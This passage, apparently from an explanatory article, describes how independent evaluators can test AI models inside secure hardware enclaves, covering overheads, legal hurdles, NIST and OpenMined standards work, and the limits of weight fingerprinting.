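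Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is small enough to fit on a single AI chip. When a larger model runs on many chips, the timing of messages between them could reveal something about how it works. Nvidia measured a slowdown of less than 5% when the chips run inside an enclave. Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacles were legal agreements and code review. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind and expects the results to inform voluntary standards, which could save each new pair of organisations from negotiating everything from scratch.

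An enclave also doesn't stop a developer from swapping the model after the test. The evaluator could ask for a fingerprint of the weights in the enclave, but she could compare it with the model behind a public website only if that website also ran the model in an attested enclave.
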